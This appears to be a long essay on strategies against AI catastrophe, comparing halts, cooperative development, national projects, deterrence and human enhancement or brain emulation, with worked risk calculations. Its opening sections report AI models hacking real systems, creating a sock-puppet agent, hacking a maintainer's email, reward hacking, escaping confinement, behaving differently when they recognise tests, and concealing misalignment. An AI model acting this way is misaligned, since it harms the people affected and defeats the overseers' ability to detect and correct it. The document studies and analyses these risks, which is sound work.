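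In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. By September, the company called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after several incidents, not to the discovery of a model with a plan to seize power.

In those incidents, Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of hacking skill. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a testing partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, although a mistake had left them connected. This false information partly excuses the models. Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) recounts, from a lecture by Christiano, a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute. In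 that test, a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site, created a second agent that posed as a user to support it, and hacked the email of the person who maintained the software. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues also found that leading models secretly changed code and helped users commit fraud in simulations.

Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks were part of the cause. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its confinement, attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training and several of the company's public models misbehaved less.

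Developers can find and repair bad training tasks, and any developer could adopt the practice, but it takes constant work. During the April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, and its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A developer that skipped this work to save money might produce a model much more like the one in the experiment. Anthropic itself says that fixing the tasks wouldn't remove every cause of misalignment. Teams of agents can also fail even when each member behaves well alone.

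Christiano warns of a deeper problem with the same kind of training. It rewards a model for getting a high score, and a high score reflects real help only when the grader can tell real help from cheating. If honest work on a task succeeds 60% of the time and cheating fools the grader 80% of the time, training favours cheating. A better grader that is fooled only 50% of the time would make training favour honest work. But if the tasks become so hard that honest work succeeds only 20% of the time, training favours cheating again, even with the better grader. Graders therefore have to improve as AI takes on harder work, and eventually they would have to judge work that no human expert understands.

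In the same lectures, in November 2026, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes the accompanying definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and people are powerless to stop them. In the interview with Patel, Christiano put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if nobody slowed down. These are one person's judgements, but they deserve attention because Christiano helped create the method being criticised and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

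All of this evidence comes from systems weaker than a superintelligence, so it does not settle how hard a superintelligence will be to align. It does count against the view that good behaviour comes automatically with greater intelligence. Carlsmith, who thinks alignment may turn out to be extremely hard, objects to plans that seem to amount to "and if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die". Spreading safe methods is such a plan unless developers are also willing to wait when they have no safe method.

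### Knowing that a method works

Developers can't adopt the right method, and regulators can't require it, unless they can tell it from one that merely makes a model look safe. Testing for the difference is hard because models increasingly recognise tests. Christiano said in another of the lectures that models were already adjusting their behaviour to what they thought an evaluator wanted (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). The blogger cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that internal signs that the model had recognised a test were connected to a choice it made in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little indication of how much recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

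Large numbers of good results can also be misleading. After finding its incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the same four serious cases, or roughly one in 120 million. But in most of those transcripts, the model had no opportunity to break into anything. The company had found three of the four cases among about 141,000 test runs in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. That rate is more than 2,000 times as high and is more relevant to deciding whether to give an AI internet access. No test so far has shown what a model would do with a real chance to take control of a country.

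Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case for safety by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without getting caught. Anthropic acknowledges that it could be wrong, and thezvi notes that many of the report's other claims would then fail too. The company overlooked its models' accidental internet access until events at OpenAI prompted it to look, which is a reason to doubt that it would notice something subtler.

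Outside reviewers provide some protection against a company's wishful thinking. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that it relied entirely on what Anthropic had written and that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a reviewer who sees only the company's own account can find errors in its reasoning, not facts that it missed, which embedded evaluators could find.

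Evidence that a method works is convincing only if it includes successes that a model could not produce through rehearsal alone. For example, one team could secretly train harmful goals into some models, and a second team would have to identify which ones. The method's inventors could predict how a much more capable model would behave before anyone had trained it. Researchers could suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test and check that it still behaved well. Other laboratories would then need to repeat these results on their own models. The problems should also be new to the people who designed the defences because, as thezvi argues, ruling out eight dangers that a company has prepared for is little evidence about a ninth.

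Even then, the evidence would cover AI only up to some level of capability. That could be enough if, as Carlsmith hopes, a safe AI at that level helped design the next one. A licence based on such evidence would need to state the level it covered and expire when a developer went beyond it.

### Safe for whom?

Even a perfect alignment method would not prevent misuse or tyranny. Turchin and colleagues concede that a customer could use one to give an AI a "dangerous, egoistic goal". A dictator might hesitate to put an AI in command of an army if it could turn against him, and a reliable alignment method would remove that reason for caution.

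The case for sharing a working method with every developer, including untrusted ones, is stronger the harder alignment is, because accidents are then more likely without the method. Suppose one of ten developers is malicious, with a 5% chance of deliberately causing a catastrophe if its AI is unreliable and a 20% chance if its AI obeys. If the method cuts every developer's accident risk from 10% to 1%, sharing it with all ten lowers the total risk of catastrophe from 67% to 28%. But if accidents were already unlikely, and the method cuts each developer's risk from 1% to 0.1%, sharing it raises the total from 14% to 21%.

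The usual reply is to combine the method with rules about who may use powerful AI and for what. Anthropic already does something like this with a single model. It offers the public Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, and offers users it has vetted Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. Governments could require such limits everywhere and refuse licences to developers who won't apply them.

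This is a reasonable answer to terrorists and criminals, provided they can't build or steal a comparable model. It is much weaker against a government that itself misuses AI, because that government would be issuing the licences. Restraining the government would take something outside its control, such as a treaty that gave other countries the right to inspect its systems, or AI that refused certain orders whoever gave them.

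## Enhancing humans or joining them to AI

The plans described so far treat AI as something separate from people, which somebody has to restrain, guard against or make safe. Another class works on the people instead, by making them more capable or making them part of the AI. Turchin and colleagues call it "humans inside AI". It has four main forms:

- brain-computer interfaces, which are devices that link a person's brain to a computer and perhaps through it to an AI;
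- brain emulation, or "uploading", which means running a copy of a human mind on a computer;
- genetic or other biological enhancement of intelligence;
- organisations, such as companies or states, in which people and AI improve together.

Turchin and colleagues explain the attraction. If an AI grows around a human core, there are no longer two agents to align with each other, only one whose values develop over time. The argument has four premises:

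1. A mind that begins as human already has human values, so nobody has to align it.
2. It can match the AI that other people build.
3. It arrives in time.
4. It keeps its values as it changes.

### Linking brains to computers

People speak and type slowly, so a direct link to the brain might help them keep up with machines. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, hopes that faster links will lead to a symbiosis with AI, as Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*

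The brain implants of 2026 are impressive medical devices. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man paralysed by motor neurone disease who has 256 electrodes in his brain. He used them at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job. He communicated at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation.

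Neuralink's implant has 1,024 channels, according to *Recent applications of neural interfaces in musculoskeletal disorders*. That is one channel for every 84 million neurons in the brain. In November 2026 American regulators allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, whose results can support an application to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that just over 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's earlier studies.

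Adding channels between a person and an AI may not make the person think faster. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, although the senses take in about a billion. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. Supervising an AI takes deliberate thought, so the limit would still mostly apply even if they are right. If someone working with an AI spends a tenth of the time speaking or typing and the rest thinking, an instantaneous link would make them only 11% faster.

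An implant could save more time by acting on thoughts before the person has settled on them. But as Jiang points out, the brain also prepares words and actions that the person then rejects. Waiting for confirmation would return the system to human speed, and the person would lose some control over it without that step.

An interface to a separate AI does not change that AI's goals. The person and the AI are still two agents, so the first premise fails for this form unless somebody has already aligned the AI.

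### Copying a brain

The first premise is more plausible for brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the processes inside a brain, from a simulation, which reproduces only its outward behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent a memory, while an emulation would either remember the event or report that it couldn't.

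To build an emulation, researchers have to record a brain's activity, map its wiring and turn both into a working model. The table combines researchers' findings on recording and mapping with neuron counts from the web edition of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025).

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About ten complete maps | About half |
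| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete maps of the adult brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons | About one million |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Tiny areas, in patients |

Computer models of the worm reproduce some simple behaviour, and models of the fly's brain have predicted how its neurons respond during feeding and grooming. But Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, acknowledges that nobody has a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. A wiring map leaves out much of the chemistry that determines how neurons behave, and most models omit the chemical signals that adjust whole circuits. A copy must also keep learning as the original would, or it will be of little use as a researcher.

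The cost of mapping brains is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm map and roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion. AI accounts for much of the drop. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate for the mouse brain of $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for humans to check the results. Newer AI methods have cut the cost of checking to about that of imaging.

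Recording living neurons is harder to scale up. Zanichelli and colleagues describe recording 100 million neurons at once, slightly more than a mouse has, as a challenge for the coming decade. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. By contrast, Christiano thinks superintelligence could plausibly arrive within a year, which is one of the shorter forecasts. Even if superintelligence takes longer, emulation would not necessarily come first, because AI good enough to speed up brain science would probably speed up AI research too.

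Even a successful copy of a human brain might not match AI. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron for a mouse brain. At the same rate, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips. Engineers might greatly reduce this requirement, but an AI system designed only to do research does not have to reproduce everything else a brain does.

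### Smarter people and a long halt

Some supporters of a halt want enhancement because they don't expect people to solve alignment with their present abilities. Carlsmith reports that MIRI's leaders favour pausing AI, enhancing human intelligence (perhaps by uploading), and leaving alignment to the smarter people who result. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes much the same objection as Scher and colleagues to giving the job to AI, and adds that nobody could reliably check the AI's answer.

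Enhanced people would also have to explain their answer to everyone else. But they would start with familiar motives and have the same reasons as other people to want the answer to be right.

Biological enhancement would be slow. Suppose a genetic score explained a tenth of the variation in intelligence, and parents chose the highest-scoring of ten embryos. Siblings differ less than strangers do, so the average gain would be

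$$15 \times \sqrt{0.1} \times \sqrt{0.5} \times 1.54 \approx 5\ \text{IQ points},$$

where 15 points is the standard deviation of IQ and 1.54 is how many standard deviations the best of ten is above average. A better score or repeated selection could do more. But a child born in 2028 would not be a 25-year-old researcher until 2053. Treating adults would avoid the wait, but intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so changing a few of them would achieve little.

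The halt would therefore have to last for decades. The training limit in MIRI's draft treaty would last 30 years only if algorithms improved at about a seventh of their former pace, by the same arithmetic used earlier. Carlsmith mentions that a narrow AI for science might shorten the wait by helping with emulation, and the draft treaty would permit such AI.

An enhancement programme could also undermine the halt. People clever enough to solve alignment could also find better ways of building AI, and some might want to. Similarly, brain research may reveal methods that engineers can use in an AI that works somewhat like a brain but lacks a person's values. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists this "neuromorphic" AI as a probable danger of pursuing emulation. Inspectors might then have to watch neuroscience laboratories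 as well as AI companies.

### Whether everyone else would be safe

A perfect copy of a person would have that person's values, including the bad ones. Turchin and colleagues accept that a human core whose values conflict with those of the rest of humanity would recreate the alignment problem, so much depends on the ethics of the person chosen. Those ethics matter most in their idea of making a single copied mind the world's guardian.

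Carlsmith doubts that human motives are as reassuring as they seem. People are mostly safe to live among because laws, rivals and other people's strength limit what any one person can do. There is no long record of humans routinely declining total power when they could easily have seized it. Humans may be fairly kind by default, but they don't readily let others switch them off or rewrite their goals, as an AI is expected to under some alignment plans.

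Sharing power among several people reduces the risk of abuse if they differ. Suppose each candidate has a 10% chance of abusing unlimited power. If three unrelated candidates decide by majority, the chance that at least two are abusers is 2.8%. With three copies of the same person, the chance is still about 10%, because the copies would probably all behave the same way. For the same reason, a million copies of one trusted scientist could do a lot of work but would provide hardly any oversight of one another.

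Values can also change after copying. *Superintelligence 27* notes that people understand ordinary minds fairly well but know much less about how a modified emulation would behave. It adds that preserving someone's values might take a more accurate copy than producing a useful worker would. A company could therefore have a commercial reason to stop improving its copies before they are accurate enough to preserve values.

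Copying decent people accurately would not guarantee a decent society of copies, because competition could change the population even if no single copy changed its mind. Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Suppose one copy in a thousand is willing to be erased whenever its task is done, and this makes such copies so profitable that their number quadruples each year while the number of others doubles. After ten years they would be about half the population.

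### Organisations and the second transition

Organisations that combine people and AI already exist, so they need no scientific breakthrough. In 2019 Turchin and colleagues thought the most plausible route to a mild form of superintelligence was the gradual improvement of several such organisations, and named Google as the leader. They also imagined states developing in the same way while keeping most of their laws and people.

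This form arrives in time, but people may not remain part of it. In chess, people working with programs beat programs alone until the programs became so strong that human advice added almost nothing. At Google DeepMind, people were still involved in most code changes in October 2026. If that share falls because the AI no longer needs help, the company will become more capable and less human. Keeping people in the important jobs would then hold the company back, and competitors could gain an advantage by not doing so.

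Every approach in this class is threatened by what Bostrom calls the "second transition", to an AI that no longer needs people. Emulated people could build an artificial mind better than their own, and an enhanced person's AI tools could surpass their user. Turchin and colleagues conclude that any system with humans inside it would need AI police to prevent such a transition.

*Superintelligence 27* gives reasons to expect the second transition, from brain emulations to AI, to be safer than going straight to AI. Emulated people would be numerous and fast, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them. If they were also smarter than people today, they might be better at controlling it. The developer that produced the first emulations might have a long enough lead to build AI without rushing. However, humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one.

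Suppose going straight to AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and moving to emulation carries 10%. Emulation first is safer overall only if the risk $r$ in the second transition satisfies

$$1 - 0.9\,(1-r) < 0.30, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r < 22\%.$$

The emulated people would therefore have to reduce the danger from AI by more than a quarter just to make up for the risk of creating them. They could do this by solving alignment, agreeing to a halt or policing other developers. Each of these would be a different kind of global solution, which enhancement might make easier to achieve but could not replace.

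### Consent, inequality and copied minds

Brain implants already raise questions about consent. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, cite a review that found only 67 people with implants in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023. In one programme, 14 participants had 68 device-related problems, six of them serious, over about 33 years of combined use. Someone who cannot speak may reasonably accept that risk, but a healthy employee who fears losing a job to AI might accept it less freely.

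People can also come to depend on an implant. Xing and colleagues describe a woman in Utrecht whose implant was her only way to start a conversation for more than three years. She stopped using it after seven and a half years, when her control became unreliable. Good rules could require companies to provide long-term support and a fallback, though these would be hard to provide for someone whose thinking had come to rely on the device.

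An embryo cannot consent to enhancement. Defenders reply that no child chooses its genes or schooling. This reply is fair if the treatment is safe and benefits the child, but weaker if the purpose is to produce alignment researchers, since the child may prefer another career.

Enhancement may also give rich families or powerful countries an advantage that they can pass on. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* lists equitable access among the ethical questions that implants raise, along with privacy and autonomy. Many expensive technologies become cheaper over time, and governments could pay for enhancement as they pay for vaccines. But an early lead in intelligence could help those who have it keep the next improvement for themselves, so governments might have to start providing enhancement before the technology was very powerful.

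Copying human minds raises the hardest ethical questions. Mapping the brain's wiring destroys the brain, so a volunteer would have to be dead already or agree to die. The volunteer's consent also doesn't settle what other people may do to the copy. Early copies might be confused or in pain, and a company could run thousands of them and delete the failures. Even an obedient copy that passed every safety test could still be a slave. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, treats the moral status of machines as a separate question from whether they are safe for people.

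A copy of a person might not be conscious, in which case nobody would be harmed, but the plan relies on the copy being enough like a person to keep a person's values, which makes it harder to assume that the copy is too different to have rights. It would be better to give copies rights from the start, including the right to refuse work, though this would make them slower and more expensive to use in a race against AI. Governments would also have to decide who may vote, because anyone who could afford the chips could create a million voters who shared their views.

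## Comparing the proposals by what they assume

Like human enhancement, most of the other plans lean on one another. They differ mainly in what has to be true for them to work. Seven assumptions account for most of the difference:

- Alignment: somebody can align very capable AI before the world needs it.
- Time: enough years remain before dangerous AI arrives to set the plan up.
- Slow takeoff: AI takes months or years, and not weeks, to go from human level to far beyond it.
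- Verification: outsiders can find out what developers are doing.
- Restraint: rivals hold back, whether willingly or under threat.
- Defence: defences keep up with attacks.
- Trust: the people who end up with power over AI use it well.

In the table, a plan "needs" an assumption if it would probably stop being a global solution without it. An assumption "helps" if the plan could still work without it, but at greater risk or cost. A dash means the assumption makes little difference. These are judgements, and supporters of each plan would dispute some of them.

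| Class | Alignment | Time | Slow takeoff | Verification | Restraint | Defence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting | Helps | Needs | Helps | Needs | Needs | – | Helps |
| Slowing | Needs | Helps | Helps | Needs | Needs | Helps | Helps |
| One controlling project | Needs | Helps | Mixed | Needs, if joint | Needs | – | Needs |
| Deterrence | Helps | Helps | Needs | Needs | Needs | Partly reversed | Helps |
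| Many AIs with strong defences | Needs | Needs | Needs | Helps | – | Needs | Helps |
| Spreading safe methods | Needs | Needs | Helps | Needs | Helps | Needs | Helps |
| Human enhancement | Helps | Needs | Helps | – | – | – | Needs |

The main attraction of a halt is that it works while alignment remains unsolved, but governments can't end it safely until somebody solves alignment. Deterrence is similar. Every plan that allows continued work on more capable AI needs alignment to succeed along the way.

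Halting and slowing both need verification, but a halt needs more. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an American and Chinese slowdown, relies on inspectors finding about 98.5% of the world's existing AI chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*. A secret project with the other 1.5% would probably stay behind lawful developers as long as they kept improving their AI, but if they all stopped, even a slow secret project would eventually overtake them.

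A national project doesn't require an agreement with its rivals, but it still depends on their restraint, because a rival could end the plan by catching up or bombing the project's data centres. The takeoff entry is "mixed" because rapid progress helps the project turn a lead into control but leaves less time for alignment. The oddest entry is for deterrence, which in one respect needs attack to stay easier than defence, because rivals can't threaten data centres that nobody can damage.

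Spreading safe methods requires verifying both the method and its use. It also requires good defences, because alignment doesn't prevent misuse. Human enhancement probably needs decades. A halt could provide that time, but the combined plan would then require everything the halt requires.

Counting the entries marked "needs" is a poor way to choose between plans. A plan that needs four things, each 90% likely, has a 66% chance of getting them all, while a plan that needs two things, each 60% likely, has a 36% chance. These calculations use invented figures and treat the assumptions as independent, but real assumptions tend to come true or fail together. A slow takeoff, for example, gives people more time to build defences and to catch cheats.

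Plans also fail in different ways when an assumption turns out to be false:

| Class | If this is false | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Halting | Verification | A secret project advances while everyone who obeys the treaty stands still |
| Slowing | Alignment | The extra time runs out, and developers must either stop or release AI they can't control |
| One controlling project | Trust | Its leaders make a tyranny permanent |
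| Deterrence | Slow takeoff | The leader finishes before anyone responds, or a frightened rival attacks too early |
| Many AIs with strong defences | Defence | A single attacker or rogue AI causes a catastrophe |
| Spreading safe methods | Alignment | Developers everywhere rely on the same faulty method and fail together |
| Human enhancement | Time | AI arrives before the enhanced people can help |

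Enhancement would do the least harm if it failed, because the world would be roughly where it would have been anyway, unless AI developers had learned something useful from the brain research. The failure of a single project would be the worst, because the project would have removed the rivals who might have corrected its mistakes. A cautious person could reasonably choose a proposal with a lower chance of success if people could still repair the damage from its failure.

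### Mapping strategies by difficulty and time

Governance researchers have mapped three strategies (cooperative development, strategic advantage and a global moratorium) against two unknowns: how hard alignment is, and how soon AI will be able to replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically important task. Cooperative development covers much of what the tables above call "spreading safe methods" and "many AIs with strong defences", while strategic advantage is a national or allied form of "one controlling project".

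The researchers measure difficulty on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, today's training techniques are enough. At 4 to 7, alignment takes techniques that are still experimental, such as tools for reading an AI's internal workings. At 8 to 10, it takes a fundamentally new approach or is impossible. In simplified form, the map looks like this:

| Time remaining | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
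| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if very little time remains | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with stricter rules, or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

If alignment is very hard, it hardly matters who wins a race, because any winner would lose control of the AI, so the moratorium fills most of the right-hand column. If alignment is fairly easy but time is short, the researchers worry more about misuse and rivals, so a strong lead looks more useful. If more than twenty years remain, they expect ordinary regulation and research to have a good chance of catching up, however hard alignment is.

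They judge outcomes by an ordered list of criteria. The first priority is to avoid extinction and any permanent future with more suffering than flourishing. The second is to avoid a lasting authoritarian order and keep life at least as good as in today's liberal democracies. The third is to leave people free to keep changing their values.

The map also assumes that the reader is roughly indifferent between the three strategies before considering the two unknowns, and that governments could carry out any of them. The researchers admit that this indifference is unrealistic, but they adopt it to isolate the effect of difficulty and time. Someone who expects a race to cause a world war should still oppose strategic advantage, though a little less firmly in the cells where the map favours it.

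This assumption produces a strange result in the top row, where a moratorium looks best when the least time remains, even though it probably takes longer to arrange than either alternative. The map doesn't show this problem because it leaves out feasibility. The same researchers separately rank cooperative development as the easiest strategy to get governments to adopt and a moratorium as the hardest.

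Their views also shape the choice of cooperative development as the default, which they make largely because it concentrates power the least. Someone less afraid of concentrated power would assign strategic advantage to more cells. They also treat takeoff speed and the offence-defence balance as part of the two axes, arguing that long timelines usually mean a slow takeoff and that hard alignment usually favours attackers. If AI improved slowly for twenty years and then suddenly sped up, the advice in the bottom row would be bad.

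Forecasters disagree about which row the world is in. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise a July interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. The map uses a slightly different milestone, but his forecast points to the top row, where cooperative development no longer appears.

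### Rating the dangers

Barnett and Scher rated their four scenarios on each of the four catastrophes:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings come from their own analysis, not from a measurement or survey. Because they expect loss of control by default, they give a "high" in the first column to any scenario in which somebody builds superintelligence quickly. They list "difficult to implement" as a separate drawback of the halt, so its ratings seem to describe a halt that governments have managed to set up. A halt that collapsed after three years might deserve very different ratings.

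A rough test shows how much depends on their view of alignment. Score each "low" as 1, "mid" as 2 and "high" as 3, so that a lower total is better. The halt scores 5, sabotage 8, and the other two 10 each. Now suppose that alignment is easy and give every scenario a "low" for loss of control. The halt still scores 5, against 7 for sabotage and 8 for the others. Someone relaxed about alignment would also have to dispute the ratings for war or misuse to reach a different order. The low rating for war is the obvious candidate, given that MIRI's later draft treaty allows air strikes. Raising it to "high" would bring the halt level with sabotage at 7. (Adding scores treats the four dangers as equally important, which few people believe, and leaves out the benefits that a halt would delay.)

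Alignment researchers who compared hopeful futures by what AI does in them also considered how much each future relies on people acting safely, which neither scheme addresses directly. An AI that governs the world by itself is dangerous mainly while people are designing it. An AI that carries out one decisive task on command tempts its users for as long as they have it and could give them more power than their judgement can handle, even though it sounds more modest.

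One researcher objected that a careful team might use such an AI once, to shut down dangerous projects, and so avoid most of these problems. The reply was that careful users make failure less likely, but the plan still depends on them. Likewise, "needs" under trust in the assumptions table means that a proposal depends entirely on the people who hold power, however admirable they are.

### Comparing by political will

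Political will is the main variable for Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, which describes five levels of it:

- Plan A has strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work.
- Plan B has one to three years, which the American government secures.
- Plan C relies on the leading company spending its lead of two to nine months on safety.
- Plan D has a small team inside a company that otherwise gives the problem little support.
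- Plan E has almost no dedicated effort.

The estimated risk of an AI takeover rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. These figures are also one researcher's judgement, but they quantify an effect the map leaves out. If they are even roughly right, how seriously people treat the danger changes the risk by a factor of ten.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* labels its plans with similar letters. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes Plan A as a slowdown agreed with China, Plan B as sabotaging rivals to gain time, Plan C as using up the leader's advantage, and Plan D as a race. There is also Plan S, which shuts AI development down. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, which would delay superintelligence by ten years, and calls it the least bad plan the project knows of. Kokotajlo still puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. This is about twice Greenblatt's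 figure, but Kokotajlo's covers more than an AI takeover.

*AI 2040* is sympathetic to Plan S but rejects it, predicting that an agreement to stop would be unstable. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the New START nuclear treaty and its predecessor lasted a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A plan that achieves nothing until year thirty would need an agreement as durable as New START and its predecessor. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts Plan A because he thinks people who work on alignment with the help of AIs will probably settle on wrong answers and press on when they should stop.

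Plan S and Plan A make different assumptions about how long a deal would last and how many years alignment would take. If a deal could hold for forty years and alignment takes thirty, Plan S is better. Plan A is better if a deal would collapse after twelve years and ten years of work with AI's help are enough to solve alignment. If the deal lasts twelve years and alignment takes thirty, either plan would need a lot of luck to work.

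### When a halt is the safer choice

A worked example shows how the choice depends on the difficulty of alignment. All of its numbers are invented. Suppose a halt carries a 15% risk of catastrophe in any case, because it might collapse or lead to war. Cooperative development carries a 5% risk if alignment is easy and a 60% risk if it is hard. If $p$ is the chance that alignment is hard, the halt is safer when

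$$0.05\,(1-p) + 0.60\,p > 0.15, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{0.10}{0.55} \approx 18\%.$$

Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that alignment is hard should prefer cooperative development, which then has a total risk of 10.5%. At 30%, the risk of cooperative development rises to 21.5%, and the halt is safer. A person can therefore think that alignment is probably easy and still favour a halt.

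The calculation so far counts only the risk of catastrophe. To include lost benefits, let a catastrophe be worth 0 and a good future with advanced AI be worth 1, and suppose that a successful halt gives up a share $b$ of that value. The halt is then the better choice when

$$0.85\,(1-b) > 0.95 - 0.55\,p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{0.10 + 0.85\,b}{0.55}.$$

The threshold moves a long way when one number changes:

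| Change to the example | A halt is better if the chance of hard alignment exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| The halt's own risk is 25% | 36% |
| Cooperative development carries only a 30% risk if alignment is hard | 40% |
| The halt gives up 10% of a good future's value | 34% |
| The halt gives up 20% of it | 49% |

In this example, the halt is never the better choice if it gives up more than about 53% of the value, even if alignment is certain to be hard. People who give great weight to future generations will use a small $b$, and a patient hoping for a cure may use a large one.

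*Introducing Plan A* gives another reason to expect the halt's own risk to grow with its length. AI might help prevent nuclear wars and engineered pandemics, so a longer delay leaves the world exposed to them for longer. If AI could have removed a 0.3% yearly chance of catastrophe from these dangers, a thirty-year halt would add nearly nine percentage points of risk, which is most of the difference between the table's first two rows. The essay holds that this consideration allows a delay of decades but not centuries.

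### Changing course

Nobody has to choose one plan for good. People could begin with cooperative development and switch to a halt if alignment proved hard. Suppose the chance that it is hard is 30%, and that a late halt carries a 20% risk instead of 15%. If $w$ is the chance that clear evidence of the difficulty arrives in time, the risk of starting cooperatively is

$$0.7\times 5\% + 0.3\times\big(w\times 20\% + (1-w)\times 60\%\big) = 21.5\% - 12\%\times w.$$

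This is lower than the 15% risk of an immediate halt only if $w$ exceeds 54%. Whether waiting to see is a sound strategy therefore depends on how reliable warnings are. Kokotajlo suggests they may be unreliable, because an intelligent AI that realised it was misaligned might conceal this until it no longer had to. The evidence would then arrive too late to switch.

The governance researchers who mapped these strategies consider cooperative development the easiest to switch away from, since governments can tighten its rules step by step until they amount to a moratorium. Strategic advantage is the hardest, because a race destroys the trust that any later agreement would need. Governments could move from a moratorium to cooperative development by raising the limits gradually, though a stock of unused chips would make this dangerous. The researchers think that going from a moratorium to a race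 for strategic advantage is infeasible. It may be infeasible as a deliberate policy, but one would expect a race if a moratorium collapsed in mutual suspicion.

Even the flexible strategy loses options as time passes. Scher and colleagues warn that some developments in AI would rule out robust monitoring, and *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of training that needs so little computing power that a university's computers could handle it. A government that wants to keep the option of a halt has to start tracking chips well before it decides to impose one.

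Carlsmith uses the term "waystations" for intermediate goals such as a global pause, access to enhanced human workers, and safe access to AI that can do alignment research, and stresses that each one needs a route onward. MIRI's leaders favour one such route, a pause that leads to enhanced people. Soares sees another, in which an attempt at Plan A uncovers such alarming evidence that world leaders switch to Plan S. They would then have to stop in the middle of a boom. Under *AI 2040*, the economy would be roughly doubling each year by then, only 8% of Americans would still have jobs, and most people would be living on a dividend paid for by AI. Plan A allows its pause to continue indefinitely if alignment stays unsolved, so stopping would be legal, but the politics would be much harder.

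### Combining plans

Plan A is itself a combination of four principles, which Rodriguez and Cox list as buying time, making AI research completely transparent, spreading AI widely, and keeping progress reversible. Publishing the research would let other companies catch up with the leaders, so no single company could dominate.

The fourth principle deals with the hardware overhang. By the time a deal collapsed, the world might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power, so the parties would destroy the data centres they had built since the deal began. This threat also gives each party a reason not to break the deal.

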